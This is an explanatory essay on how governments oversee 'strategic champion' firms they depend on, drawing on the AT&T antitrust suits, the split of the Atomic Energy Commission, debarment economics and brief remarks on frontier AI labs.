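# How governments oversee firms they depend on, from telephone monopolies and defence contractors to AI labs

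## What a strategic champion is, and how dependence can change oversight

A *strategic champion* is a firm that a state relies on for defence, energy, communications or technological standing and cannot quickly replace. Such firms supply telephone networks, nuclear reactors, submarines, airliners, advanced chips and, most recently, the strongest AI models. Governments have to oversee them as they do any other firm. *Oversight* is the power to see what a firm does, judge it against a standard, and stop or punish it. But the government is also a strategic champion's customer and often its sponsor, and closing the firm would hurt the country as well as the shareholders.

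For much of the twentieth century, the US government had to oversee a telephone monopoly, AT&T, that it also depended on. In 2026 it faced the same problem with frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Early that year the Trump administration labelled one of them, Anthropic, a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

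A state that needs a firm has reasons to treat it leniently. It also has reasons, and often the means, to gain much deeper access to the firm than an ordinary regulator could. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by industry.

### Telling strategic champions from other big firms

*Dependence* is how much a state would lose, and for how long, if the firm stopped supplying it. The duration matters as much as the size of the loss. An overseer can be strict with a firm that another company could replace in a month, but if a new shipyard would take ten years to build, the existing yard is protected from strict oversight for close to ten years.

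Size alone does not create dependence. A supermarket chain may employ far more people than a submarine yard, but rivals would take over its shops soon after it failed. State ownership does not create dependence either. Many countries apply the term "state enterprise" to companies in which the state holds more than half the shares, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The Role of State Ownership*. A state can own such a company and still easily do without it. Monopoly is closer to dependence, but a firm can have a monopoly on something of no strategic use. Two submarine yards can also compete for orders while both remain irreplaceable, because neither has room for the other's work.

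Economists use the older term "national champion" for a firm that a government favours so that it can compete abroad. A background note by David Spector, Antoine Chapsal and Laurent Eymard, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), describes how states create such firms. In 1967 the British government bought the country's fourteen largest steel companies and merged them into one. Brazil founded the aircraft maker Embraer as a state company in 1969, supported it with subsidies and preferential purchasing, and privatised it in 1994. Such support can make a government dependent on a firm, but a government may also spend heavily on a champion whose loss would embarrass it but do little other harm.

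Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), tie champion status to dominance and market power. That definition suits their study of the AI market's structure, but it would exclude a small company that is the only maker of a submarine valve. They also write, "Dependence is itself a national security danger."

Firms benefit from looking irreplaceable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, which described US technology companies as a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A better test of dependence than a firm's own claims is who else could do the work, and how soon. But officials who wrongly believe a firm is irreplaceable will treat it just as gently as if they were right.

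### How dependence could weaken oversight

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the public's. The usual routes are lobbying, hiring former regulators and shaping the wording of rules, all of which *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists for concentrated industries. These routes work even when the government doesn't depend on the firm. Dependence gives officials a respectable reason to be lenient. An official who overlooks a shipyard's bad welds because the navy needs the boats may sincerely believe that this serves the public, and outsiders will find it very hard to distinguish from capture.

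Sometimes the law itself creates the conflict by giving an agency a *dual mandate*, which is a duty both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. When a nuclear agency with this mandate shuts down a reactor for safety reasons, it also sets back the industry it is supposed to promote. Splitting the agency in two gives safety its own advocate, but the minister or president who oversees both halves still has to resolve the conflict.

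In a specialised industry, most of the experts may work for the firm, and a regulator short of staff may turn to *delegated certification*, in which the firm's employees make safety findings on the regulator's behalf. Toh and Mullins describe a broader loss of expertise in US defence. They write that from the end of the 1970s the government shed much of its capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchasing. They say it now largely rents its AI, which leaves it with limited capacity to oversee the models and data behind military decisions. They argue for rebuilding that capacity but do not measure how much worse oversight became. Relying on a firm's engineers need not be harmful if someone working for the government can recognise when they are wrong.

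Secrecy makes oversight harder. When a state classifies a design or a test result, academics, journalists, most legislators and the firm's competitors cannot see it. Only people with *security clearances*, official permission to see classified information after a background check, can still criticise the work, and many of them are likely to work for the firm or for the agency that buys from it.

Finally, the state may depend on a firm too much to use some penalties against it. The best example is *debarment*, which excludes a firm from new government contracts for a fixed period. Auriol and Søreide (2017) point out in *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* that governments with few bidders may be unable to do without one. Exemptions let the government keep buying from firms it needs, but if only dispensable firms are ever debarred, the rules end up condoning "illegal practices by the strong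 and powerful".

States anticipated the temptation to protect firms they depend on, at least in bribery cases. Under Article 5 of the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997), national economic interest, relations with another state and the identity of the accused must not influence an investigation or prosecution. The article does not explicitly mention national security.

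A firm may even expect the government to rescue it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses "charity hazard", the risk that a firm fails to protect itself against disaster because it counts on public help. For frontier AI, charity hazard would require at least two conditions: a catastrophe large enough to force an emergency response, and a perception that the industry is too important to the economy or national security to let fail. Strategic champions meet the second condition almost by definition.

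### How dependence could strengthen oversight

The firm often depends on the government too. A yard that builds nuclear submarines has very few lawful customers, which gives its government leverage. An ordinary regulator needs a law or a rule and must show that the firm broke it, but a dominant buyer can write a safety requirement into the contract, withhold payment, or refuse delivery until its engineers are satisfied.

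A government can also station a *resident inspector* permanently at a firm's site, who sees ordinary working days as well as what the firm prepares for visitors. For secret material, it can arrange *cleared access*, which is inspection by people with security clearances. Classification keeps information from the public, but it also gives the firm fewer grounds for withholding that information from the state. A government can also hold ordinary shares in the company, or a special share that lets it veto particular decisions, such as a foreign takeover.

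A government's bargaining power tends to be greatest before it signs a contract. Afterwards, as Sitaraman and Pascal note of sole suppliers, the firm can demand concessions and higher prices because the government has no alternative. A purchasing office under pressure to get goods on time may also accept a defect that an independent regulator would reject. One remedy is a *technical authority*, an office that has the sole power to approve departures from a safety standard and is not responsible for cost or schedule.

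More control over a firm does not guarantee more safety, because overseers can also use their powers for other purposes. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a body with strong powers over AI labs could turn safety reporting into surveillance of their capabilities, demand backdoors, or retaliate against labs that fall out of political favour.

A government can still use a penalty in bargaining when imposing it would do too much harm. Auriol and Søreide report that settlements have become a common substitute for strictly excluding suppliers from public contracts. In return for a shorter debarment, or none, a supplier may dismiss managers, pay restitution or accept an outside monitor. A state that cannot do without a firm may therefore end up knowing more about it than before.

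### A worked example

Suppose a firm can make $200 million by passing off untested parts as tested. The state catches it half the time and fines it $300 million when it does. The expected fine is 0.5 × $300 million = $150 million, so cheating leaves the firm $50 million ahead on average. Multiplying the size of a penalty by its probability in this way goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*.

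The state could raise the fine above $400 million, if the law allows it and if a sole supplier does not recover the money in the price of its next contract. Or it could inspect more closely and raise the detection rate to 70%, so that the same $300 million fine has an expected value of $210 million and cheating no longer pays. A state that cannot punish severely may therefore still be able to deter cheating by inspecting well, which is one reason resident inspectors and cleared access matter so much for firms of this kind.

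If the state also debarred the firm whenever it detected cheating, and future government contracts were worth $1 billion in profit to the firm, the expected penalty would rise from $150 million to $650 million, far above the gain from cheating. But debarment would cost the state $2 billion in lost supply, against a benefit of $0.5 billion from being rid of a dishonest supplier. Once the firm has cheated, the state is therefore $1.5 billion better off if it backs down. The firm can work this out too, so it ignores the threat, and the expected penalty falls back to $150 million.

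The firm has to be quite sure, though, that the state won't go through with debarment. If it puts the probability of debarment at *q*, its expected penalty in millions is 150 + 500*q*. Once *q* passes 10%, the expected penalty exceeds 200, which is enough to deter the firm.

Repeated dealings can create that doubt. Suppose that debarring this firm once would persuade it and others to behave, and that their better behaviour is worth $200 million a year to the state. At a discount rate of 10%, those benefits are worth $2 billion today, more than the $1.5 billion shortfall, so debarment is worthwhile. If they were worth $100 million a year, it would not be. The calculation also assumes that later governments will be equally firm, which is a strong assumption when the benefits take decades to arrive and the shortage of parts is immediate.

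A second supplier changes the result more directly. If it could make up enough of the shortfall to cut the state's loss from $2 billion to $0.4 billion, debarment would bring a net gain of $0.1 billion and the threat would be believable. Stevenson and Wagoner, who asked in *FCPA Sanctions* whether some contractors are "too big to debar", recommended diversifying suppliers for this reason. However, the state would have to pay to keep the second supplier in business even in years when nobody cheats.

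In Auriol and Søreide's model, firms can bribe an official to win a contract without competition, but face permanent exclusion if caught. When there are few bidders, excluding one raises the government's expected bill more, but it also hurts the excluded firm more, because its future contracts are worth more. With *N* bidders, the government expects to pay an amount proportional to 2/(*N* + 1), so losing one of five bidders raises its bill by a fifth, while losing one of two raises it by half.

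Suppose the chance of detection is 50%, open bidding is the better method half the time, and the other purchases are half as large. By Auriol and Søreide's formula, debarment then deters a firm with one rival if it values a dollar of next period's profit at about 76 cents or more today. With four rivals, the figure is about 93 cents. The threat therefore works best in markets with few rivals, where carrying it out costs the state most. Auriol and Søreide assume that governments enforce the rules, so their model cannot show whether a firm would believe the threat. Enforcement looks rare in practice. They cite an OECD count in which two of 427 foreign bribery cases led to debarment, though inconsistent rules and missing registers may partly explain the low number.

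Real debarment is also less severe than in the example. Under Subpart 9.4 of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies may debar firms only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment". They may let existing contracts continue, limit the exclusion to particular divisions or products, and waive it for a "compelling reason". Limiting it to products that another firm can supply harms the state less, which makes the smaller threat easier to believe.

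### Comparing one firm with another

Untested parts are a safety problem, but governments also oversee strategic champions on competition, corruption and security, usually through different offices with different stakes in the firm.

| Oversight of | What it asks | Usual overseer | Severe remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Could the product or plant hurt people? | Safety regulator, or the buyer's engineers | Grounding, shutdown, refusal of delivery |
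| Competition | Does the firm abuse its market power? | Antitrust authority, courts | Break-up |
| Corruption | Did it bribe or defraud to win business? | Prosecutors, purchasing officials | Criminal conviction, debarment |
| Security | Does it expose secrets or systems to an adversary, or sell to one? | Defence, intelligence and export-control agencies | Exclusion from networks, refusal of export licences |

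Dependence can strengthen some of the four kinds of oversight and weaken others. A defence ministry might inspect every weld on a submarine and also ask antitrust lawyers not to pursue the shipbuilder. Strict safety oversight of a firm is therefore poor evidence that anyone is checking it for bribery.

For a common yardstick it helps to start from accountability. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and bring consequences, including vetoes. He had public authorities in the European Union in mind. For a private firm and its government overseer, the definition leads to four questions:

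1. **Whom did the overseer answer to?** This goes one step above the firm, because an inspector whose superior is responsible for delivery dates is in a different position from one who reports to a legislature or a court.
2. **What could it see?** A firm's own reports, a visit by appointment, a permanent desk in the factory and the source code are very different amounts of access.
3. **What could it stop or punish?** Powers to halt work beforehand belong here alongside fines and prosecutions afterwards.
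4. **What happened?** For Bovens the possibility of sanctions is enough to make a relationship one of accountability, whether or not anyone imposes them. With a strategic champion that possibility may exist only on paper, so the record of what overseers did with their powers counts for more than the list of powers.

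## AT&T: a telephone monopoly defended by the Pentagon

In 1913 the US government accepted that a telephone network worked best as a regulated monopoly (Kauper, *The AT&T Case*, 2009), and in return AT&T promised to connect independent local exchanges to its lines. The Justice Department later sued to break the company up, first in 1949 and again in 1974. The Defense Department sided with AT&T both times. AT&T remained intact after the first suit but was broken up as a result of the second.

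### What the government needed from AT&T

In 1956 AT&T's operating companies owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). The operating companies bought their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which held more than 90% of that market. Western Electric relied on the research of Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor in 1947 and employed 6,000 people in 1950.

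The armed forces relied on AT&T. During the Second World War its Bell Labs worked on around a thousand military projects, including radar, tank radios and machines for scrambling secret messages. By the mid-1950s AT&T was building missiles and was about to win a major contract for SAGE, a computerised air-defence network, according to History of Computer Communications' online history *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title should say Western Electric). A 1964 book for new managers at Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, listed helping the government's defence and space work as one of the company's two major goals.

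AT&T also ran Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory in Albuquerque. In May 1949, four months after his Justice Department had asked a court to break up AT&T, Truman (1949) wrote to the company's president, Leroy Wilson, that the Atomic Energy Commission was about to ask Bell Labs to take over directing the laboratory. Truman described the work as "of extreme importance and urgency in the national defense".

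### The first suit and a gentle settlement

The Justice Department filed that suit on 14 January 1949. It accused AT&T and Western Electric of monopolising telephone equipment through exclusive contracts and refusals to license patents. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split Western Electric into three competing companies, and require AT&T to buy its equipment by competitive bidding and license its patents at reasonable royalties.

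Early in 1952 AT&T, with the Pentagon's support, got the case frozen on the grounds that the Korean War effort needed the company. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, AT&T pressed for dismissal. Eisenhower's Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, told Attorney General Herbert Brownell that cutting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

*AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), a study by an army colonel at the National Defense University, describes a letter of 10 July 1953 in which Wilson urged Brownell to drop the suit. Harold Greene, the judge in the second AT&T case, later cited evidence that AT&T had prepared the letter. If so, Brownell received the defendant's argument as the military's judgement, though Wilson may well have agreed with it.

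Brownell asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". At an informal meeting at the Greenbrier, a West Virginia resort, he gave the company's general counsel what the lawyer called a "friendly tip" on how to settle, according to Time's *A Most Peculiar Slap at Ma Bell*. In June 1954 AT&T submitted a list whose only major item was patent licensing. Eighteen months later the Justice Department said it would consider a settlement of that general kind.

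On 24 January 1956, the two sides agreed to a consent decree, a court order that settles a case without a verdict. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents free to any applicant except three large companies that already had cross-licensing agreements with it, and to license later patents at reasonable royalties. The decree also limited AT&T to regulated telecommunications and, as Kauper notes, work for the government, which allowed it to keep supplying the Pentagon.

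A House antitrust subcommittee began investigating the decree in 1957. Its 1959 report called the decree "devoid of merit" and blamed the failure to break up AT&T on Brownell's lack of will and the Pentagon's lobbying. Stanley Barnes, who had headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, replied that confining the company to a regulated market was enough to prevent excessive prices.

Barnes's defence assumed that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could regulate AT&T effectively, but the commission had private doubts. When the Justice Department asked for its advice in 1955, staff lawyer Bernard Strassburg drafted a paragraph admitting that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them. Another paragraph noted that the commission's powers depended on its resources. The commissioners removed both before replying, according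 to History of Computer Communications.

### What the free patents did

The decree made 7,820 patents free to use, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. To find out whether this led to more inventions, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. Citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions because inventors had to cite the patents they built on, even when they no longer had to pay for them.

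The researchers compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched by year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. They left out patents granted after the suit began, in case AT&T had changed what it patented in response.

From 1949 to 1954 the two groups attracted citations at nearly the same rate. Bell's patents began to attract more in 1955, and the gap closed in 1960, around the time the average patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, free licensing raised follow-on innovation by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. Royalties had previously been 1% to 6% of the net sales price, and small firms may have found it harder than large ones to reach a deal with AT&T.

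The rise in citations began a year before the decree. The researchers attribute this to AT&T's offer of compulsory licensing in May 1954, though it is unclear how many outside inventors would have heard of an offer made in private talks. Patent examiners also add some citations, which makes the measure noisier. Even so, the close match before 1955 is good evidence that the licensing caused most of the increase.

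None of the increase was in telecommunications, although 42% of the patents were in that field. AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. Rivals could now copy Bell's designs for free but had hardly anyone to sell their products to. The version of the study that Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 also found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The lenient settlement therefore helped American industry considerably but left in place the monopoly that had prompted the suit.

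### The second suit

By the early 1970s other companies could provide some of AT&T's services. One of them, MCI, carried long-distance calls by microwave, but it needed AT&T's local lines to reach customers, and AT&T would not connect it. The FCC had already struck down AT&T's ban on attaching outside equipment to its network, but AT&T kept finding new ways to resist.

Kauper, who headed the Antitrust Division from 1972 to 1976, recalls FCC commissioners and staff calling AT&T "unregulatable". They told him the only people who fully understood the company worked for it. His division had trouble hiring outside economists because so many had relationships with Bell Labs.

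He filed the second suit on 20 November 1974. According to the Department of Justice (1974), AT&T then had assets of more than $67 billion and its subsidiaries supplied over 80% of the country's telephones. This time the government wanted to separate the long-distance business, as well as Western Electric, from some or all of the local companies.

The case was coming to trial when Ronald Reagan took office in 1981. On 21 February his Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to the attorney general that command of the country's strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network. He urged the Justice Department not to accept any break-up that would disrupt the network. In April Weinberger's deputy, Frank Carlucci, asked for the suit to be dismissed. William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, told reporters the next day that he would take the Pentagon seriously but did not intend to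 "fold up my tent and go away".

The Pentagon then wrote a study, dated 30 June 1981, predicting that a break-up would have a "serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect" on the network. AT&T's lawyers promptly offered the study as evidence, and the judge held a hearing on where it had come from.

The Pentagon took the technical parts of its study almost entirely from AT&T, as Greene (1981) found in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* Nobody at the Defense Communications Agency, which produced the study, seemed to have the skills to verify them. The agency's general counsel testified that it previously had "no information on the Bell System network planning". His assistant testified that he had relied very little on AT&T's material, but he too was a lawyer. AT&T was also the only company to review the draft, and it received the finished study about a week before the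 Justice Department, which had brought the case.

Greene admitted the study as evidence because the Pentagon had held the same opinion since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. But he gave it less weight than an independent study, and he rebuked the Pentagon's staff for assisting the defendant in the government's own lawsuit. The Pentagon had relied on AT&T's network for decades, but it still had to ask the company what would happen if the network were broken up.

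### Why the Pentagon lost

The case against AT&T was very nearly dropped. A cabinet-level task force, which did not include the Justice Department, recommended that Reagan order a dismissal. Kauper thinks the attorney general, William French Smith, would probably have dropped the case without an order. But Smith had to recuse himself because of past ties to AT&T, and his deputy also had to stay out of it, so the decision fell to Baxter. Reagan could still have overruled him, but James Baker, the White House chief of staff, worried about the political damage if a president killed an antitrust case so soon after Watergate.

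The court made that damage more likely. Brownell had settled the first suit in private, before any judge assessed the evidence. In 1981 Greene heard the government's whole case and then refused AT&T's request to throw it out, writing that the evidence showed the company "had violated the antitrust laws". Kauper believes this convinced AT&T that it would probably lose. Congress was also considering legislation that might have been much worse for the company than Baxter's terms, according to History of Computer Communications.

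Kauper was recalling a case he had brought himself, and his account may flatter the Antitrust Division. But Bolling, who was much more sympathetic to the Pentagon, also reports that Smith and his deputy had to withdraw. The second suit could easily have ended like the first under a different attorney general.

The Pentagon's interests shaped the settlement of 8 January 1982. AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, about three-quarters of its assets, and kept Western Electric and Bell Labs. The Justice Department also lifted the 1956 limits on AT&T's business. The military therefore lost its single network manager, but its manufacturer and laboratory stayed under one owner.

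Baxter expected Greene simply to sign the agreement. Greene instead invited comments under the Tunney Act, which lets a judge decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest, and received more than 600. He accepted some of the Pentagon's worries as "legitimate subjects of concern", but wrote that its dealings with AT&T and the Justice Department since the 1950s did "not instill confidence" that they had acted only for the public. He approved a revised settlement on 24 August 1982, keeping the power to supervise it himself, and AT&T split up on 1 January 1984.

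For years afterwards, Greene in effect regulated the separated companies by ruling on what they could do, a job Kauper thinks was poorly suited to a court. Kauper nevertheless credits the break-up with some of the later fall in prices and the faster arrival of new technology.

### Coordinating many companies

Before the break-up the Pentagon could ask one company to design, run and repair a connection from end to end. Afterwards it had to deal with AT&T, seven regional groups of local companies and a growing number of competitors. The settlement required the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The Pentagon objected that the settlement gave this point of contact neither resources nor authority, and Judge Greene said he would consider both when he reviewed the reorganisation plan.

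On 13 September 1982, three weeks after Greene approved the settlement, Reagan also created the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of up to 30 senior executives who advise the president. A later NSTAC review lists AT&T's break-up as one of the reasons for creating the committee, along with the government's growing reliance on commercial networks. By the time of that review, its members came from communications, hardware, software, security, banking and aerospace companies.

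The committee supplied expertise that the government lacked, according to Nextgov's *Telecom experts gear up for new administration* (2000). The government had also lacked this expertise in 1981, but the Pentagon had asked only AT&T and a trade association largely allied with it for help with its study. Because the committee included executives from many companies, officials had a better chance of hearing when one company's account was wrong, at least where the companies' interests differed.

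According to NSTAC, one of its first recommendations was a National Coordinating Center. Industry and government representatives staffed the center together and coordinated the repair of emergency communications, according to IT Law Wiki's *National Coordinating Center for Communications*. By February 2008, 44 companies and 24 government agencies relied on it, and executives from 13 of those companies were members of NSTAC.

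In early 2000 the Center also became the telecommunications industry's information-sharing centre. According to NSTAC, the presidential directive behind such centres called for them to collect and analyse reports of vulnerabilities, threats and intrusions, and to "sanitize" the reports before passing them to industry.

Neither body regulated anyone. The committee made recommendations, and CISA's *NSTAC 40th Anniversary* (2023) describes the Center's work as day-to-day coordination between government and industry. This differs from Britain's later use of security-cleared staff to inspect Huawei's equipment. The FCC and the courts still handled cases where a telephone company overcharged its customers or shut out a competitor.

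## The American nuclear industry: one agency to promote and regulate it, then two

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, to encourage a private reactor industry and to protect the public from its hazards. The promoters and regulators of civilian nuclear power therefore worked for the same five commissioners, whereas the Pentagon had to argue with lawyers from another department when it defended AT&T.

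Congress split the agency in two in 1974. But in 2025 President Trump ordered the safety regulator to make "facilitating nuclear power" part of its mission, and his administration negotiated a share in the profits of Westinghouse, a leading reactor maker.

### An agency that needed companies to build reactors

The United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity in 1954. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) attribute the rush to develop it mainly to fear that the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian reactors. Both men worked as historians for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety regulation from the AEC, but they often criticize the AEC.

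The AEC wanted private firms to build the plants, so it depended on their willingness. It offered them research in its own laboratories, subsidies and a seven-year waiver of charges for using its fuel, but they could still refuse. In 1957 Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that his company would stop work on the Dresden power station unless the government helped insure reactor owners against a major accident. That August Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public cover to the $60 million available from private insurers.

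WASH-740, a 1957 study by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), estimated that a reactor accident could at worst cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property losses. Brookhaven National Laboratory updated the study for the AEC in 1964 and 1965, when reactors were larger, and its estimates were worse. The AEC told Congress in general terms that the consequences could be greater, but it did not release the working papers until 1973.

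The AEC had been just as reluctant to share bad news in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, did not have enough information to be sure that the reactor could run there "without public hazard". The AEC refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan and offered it only in confidence to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress.

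The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company resolve the doubts before it started the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit on so little assurance, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

In response, Congress made the advisory committee permanent, made its reports on licence applications public and required public hearings. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because the Joint Committee's chairman had attached them to the insurance bill.

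The industry grew quickly after 1963, when General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete plant for a fixed $66 million. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. But the offers helped create a market, and utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%.

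### The core cooling hearings

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. The AEC had assumed that if the fuel did melt, the containment building around the reactor would hold the radioactivity. But General Electric and Westinghouse were selling much larger reactors without enlarging the containment in proportion, and in October 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a meltdown could breach the containment. Public safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, and engineers had very little experimental evidence that it would work.

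The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho to supply that evidence. But it diverted money from the project to the fast breeder programme, despite complaints from its advisory committee and regulatory staff.

In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a simulated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency coolant ran out through the break without reaching the core. Nobody had predicted this, so the result cast doubt on the calculations the AEC relied on. It did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

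The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. Utilities were pressing it for faster licences, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the fast breeder reactor. In June 1971, before a task force on the problem had finished, the AEC published interim standards for emergency cooling, which would force some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, called the standards "operationally vague and meaningless". Walker and Wellock report that scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's reservations.

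The AEC then decided to hold one public hearing for all reactors, so that opponents could not reopen the question in every licensing case. Shortly before the hearing began, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote to the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, that the public should see its advice only in written consensus reports (*ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, 1972). This policy may have been meant to protect frank discussion, but it also kept individual members' doubts out of the hearing.

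The hearing took 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages. It exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts that the agency had hoped to settle quietly. The AEC announced its final rule in December 1973, with changes to the interim standards that Walker and Wellock describe as small but important. One change lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel during an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

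Opponents still wanted plants shut down, arguing that meeting the standards did not ensure that emergency cooling would work. The AEC answered that the law did not require an "unattainable guarantee of risk-free operation", according to the D.C. Circuit (1975), a federal appeals court. In September 1974 a senior engineer at the Idaho laboratory resigned, and the New York Times printed his accusations against the AEC on its front page.

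The duty to promote reactors seems to have harmed the AEC's candour more than its technical standards. Its regulatory staff took the failed tests seriously and imposed limits that cost utilities money. But the agency hid the tests and rushed out a rule to protect its programme, and afterwards fewer people believed what it said about safety.

### Two agencies, and an accident neither had expected

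The Joint Committee's staff had considered separating promotion from regulation after the Detroit case, but advised against it because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. The idea returned during the oil embargo of 1973–74, when Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. Critics of nuclear power could also support a split, though they wanted a stricter regulator rather than a faster one.

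President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975, as did a separate research agency that later merged into the Energy Department. The NRC took over licensing and inspection of civilian reactors. The act gave it five commissioners, whom a president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

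On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced it to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning. The split had ended the regulator's duty to promote reactors, but four years later the NRC, like the AEC before it, was still worrying mainly about large pipe breaks, which were the wrong kind of accident.

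### Resident inspectors and protected information

After Three Mile Island, the NRC expanded its resident inspector programme and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant site. Its regulations give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. The company must give them office space, and its employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. The NRC has traditionally moved inspectors to another site within seven years to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. They report to the NRC's regional offices, which can send specialists when something looks wrong.

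The NRC also controls who can see sensitive material. Its employees need security clearances, either an "L" or, for the most sensitive information, a "Q", which requires a deeper background investigation. Many details of how a plant defends itself against attack are unclassified but protected as "safeguards information". To see them, people outside the government generally need a specific reason, a fingerprint check against criminal records and a finding that they are trustworthy. Opponents of a plant who have a formal role in a licensing hearing can also apply. If approved, they may read the material under a court-style protective order, which lets them check evidence that the public cannot see.

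### The complaint that regulation became slow and costly

By the early 1990s nuclear companies were complaining that the NRC interfered too much in the daily running of their plants and gave them arbitrary performance ratings. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin, working for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, called the NRC's practices a "serious threat to America's nuclear energy resource". The firm argued that detailed rules wasted staff time on minor matters and made nuclear power too expensive to compete.

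Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, partly agreed. He said that the commission had contributed to rising costs and should look for requirements that cost more than their safety benefits justified. The NRC began to make more use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are, to concentrate on the most dangerous ones. In 1997 it required an extra containment spray system in a new Westinghouse design, although the calculations suggested that the design was safe enough without it. An earlier NRC review had found that such estimates of meltdown risk could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which is a good reason to require extra protection.

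Splitting the AEC is a weak explanation for the delays, because they began before the split. The average review of a construction permit grew from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months by 1970, and one utility executive at the time compared licensing to the Spanish Inquisition. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, whose owners applied in 1973, did not receive its operating licence until 1990, but one of the main obstacles was that neighbouring Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation.

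### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he accused the NRC of protecting Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the downsides of caution. He said the government had authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation.

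The comparison is misleading because the NRC could approve only plants that utilities proposed, and utilities stopped applying for construction permits after 1978, as Walker and Wellock note. The NRC did grant full-power operating licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980, most of which had received construction permits in the 1970s.

The order set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. It told the NRC to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, citing a 2024 law in which Congress had already told the commission not to limit those benefits unnecessarily. It also told the NRC to:

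- decide applications for new reactors within 18 months;
- reconsider its radiation limits;
- reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its oversight of operating plants;
- cut the advisory committee to the minimum the law allows.

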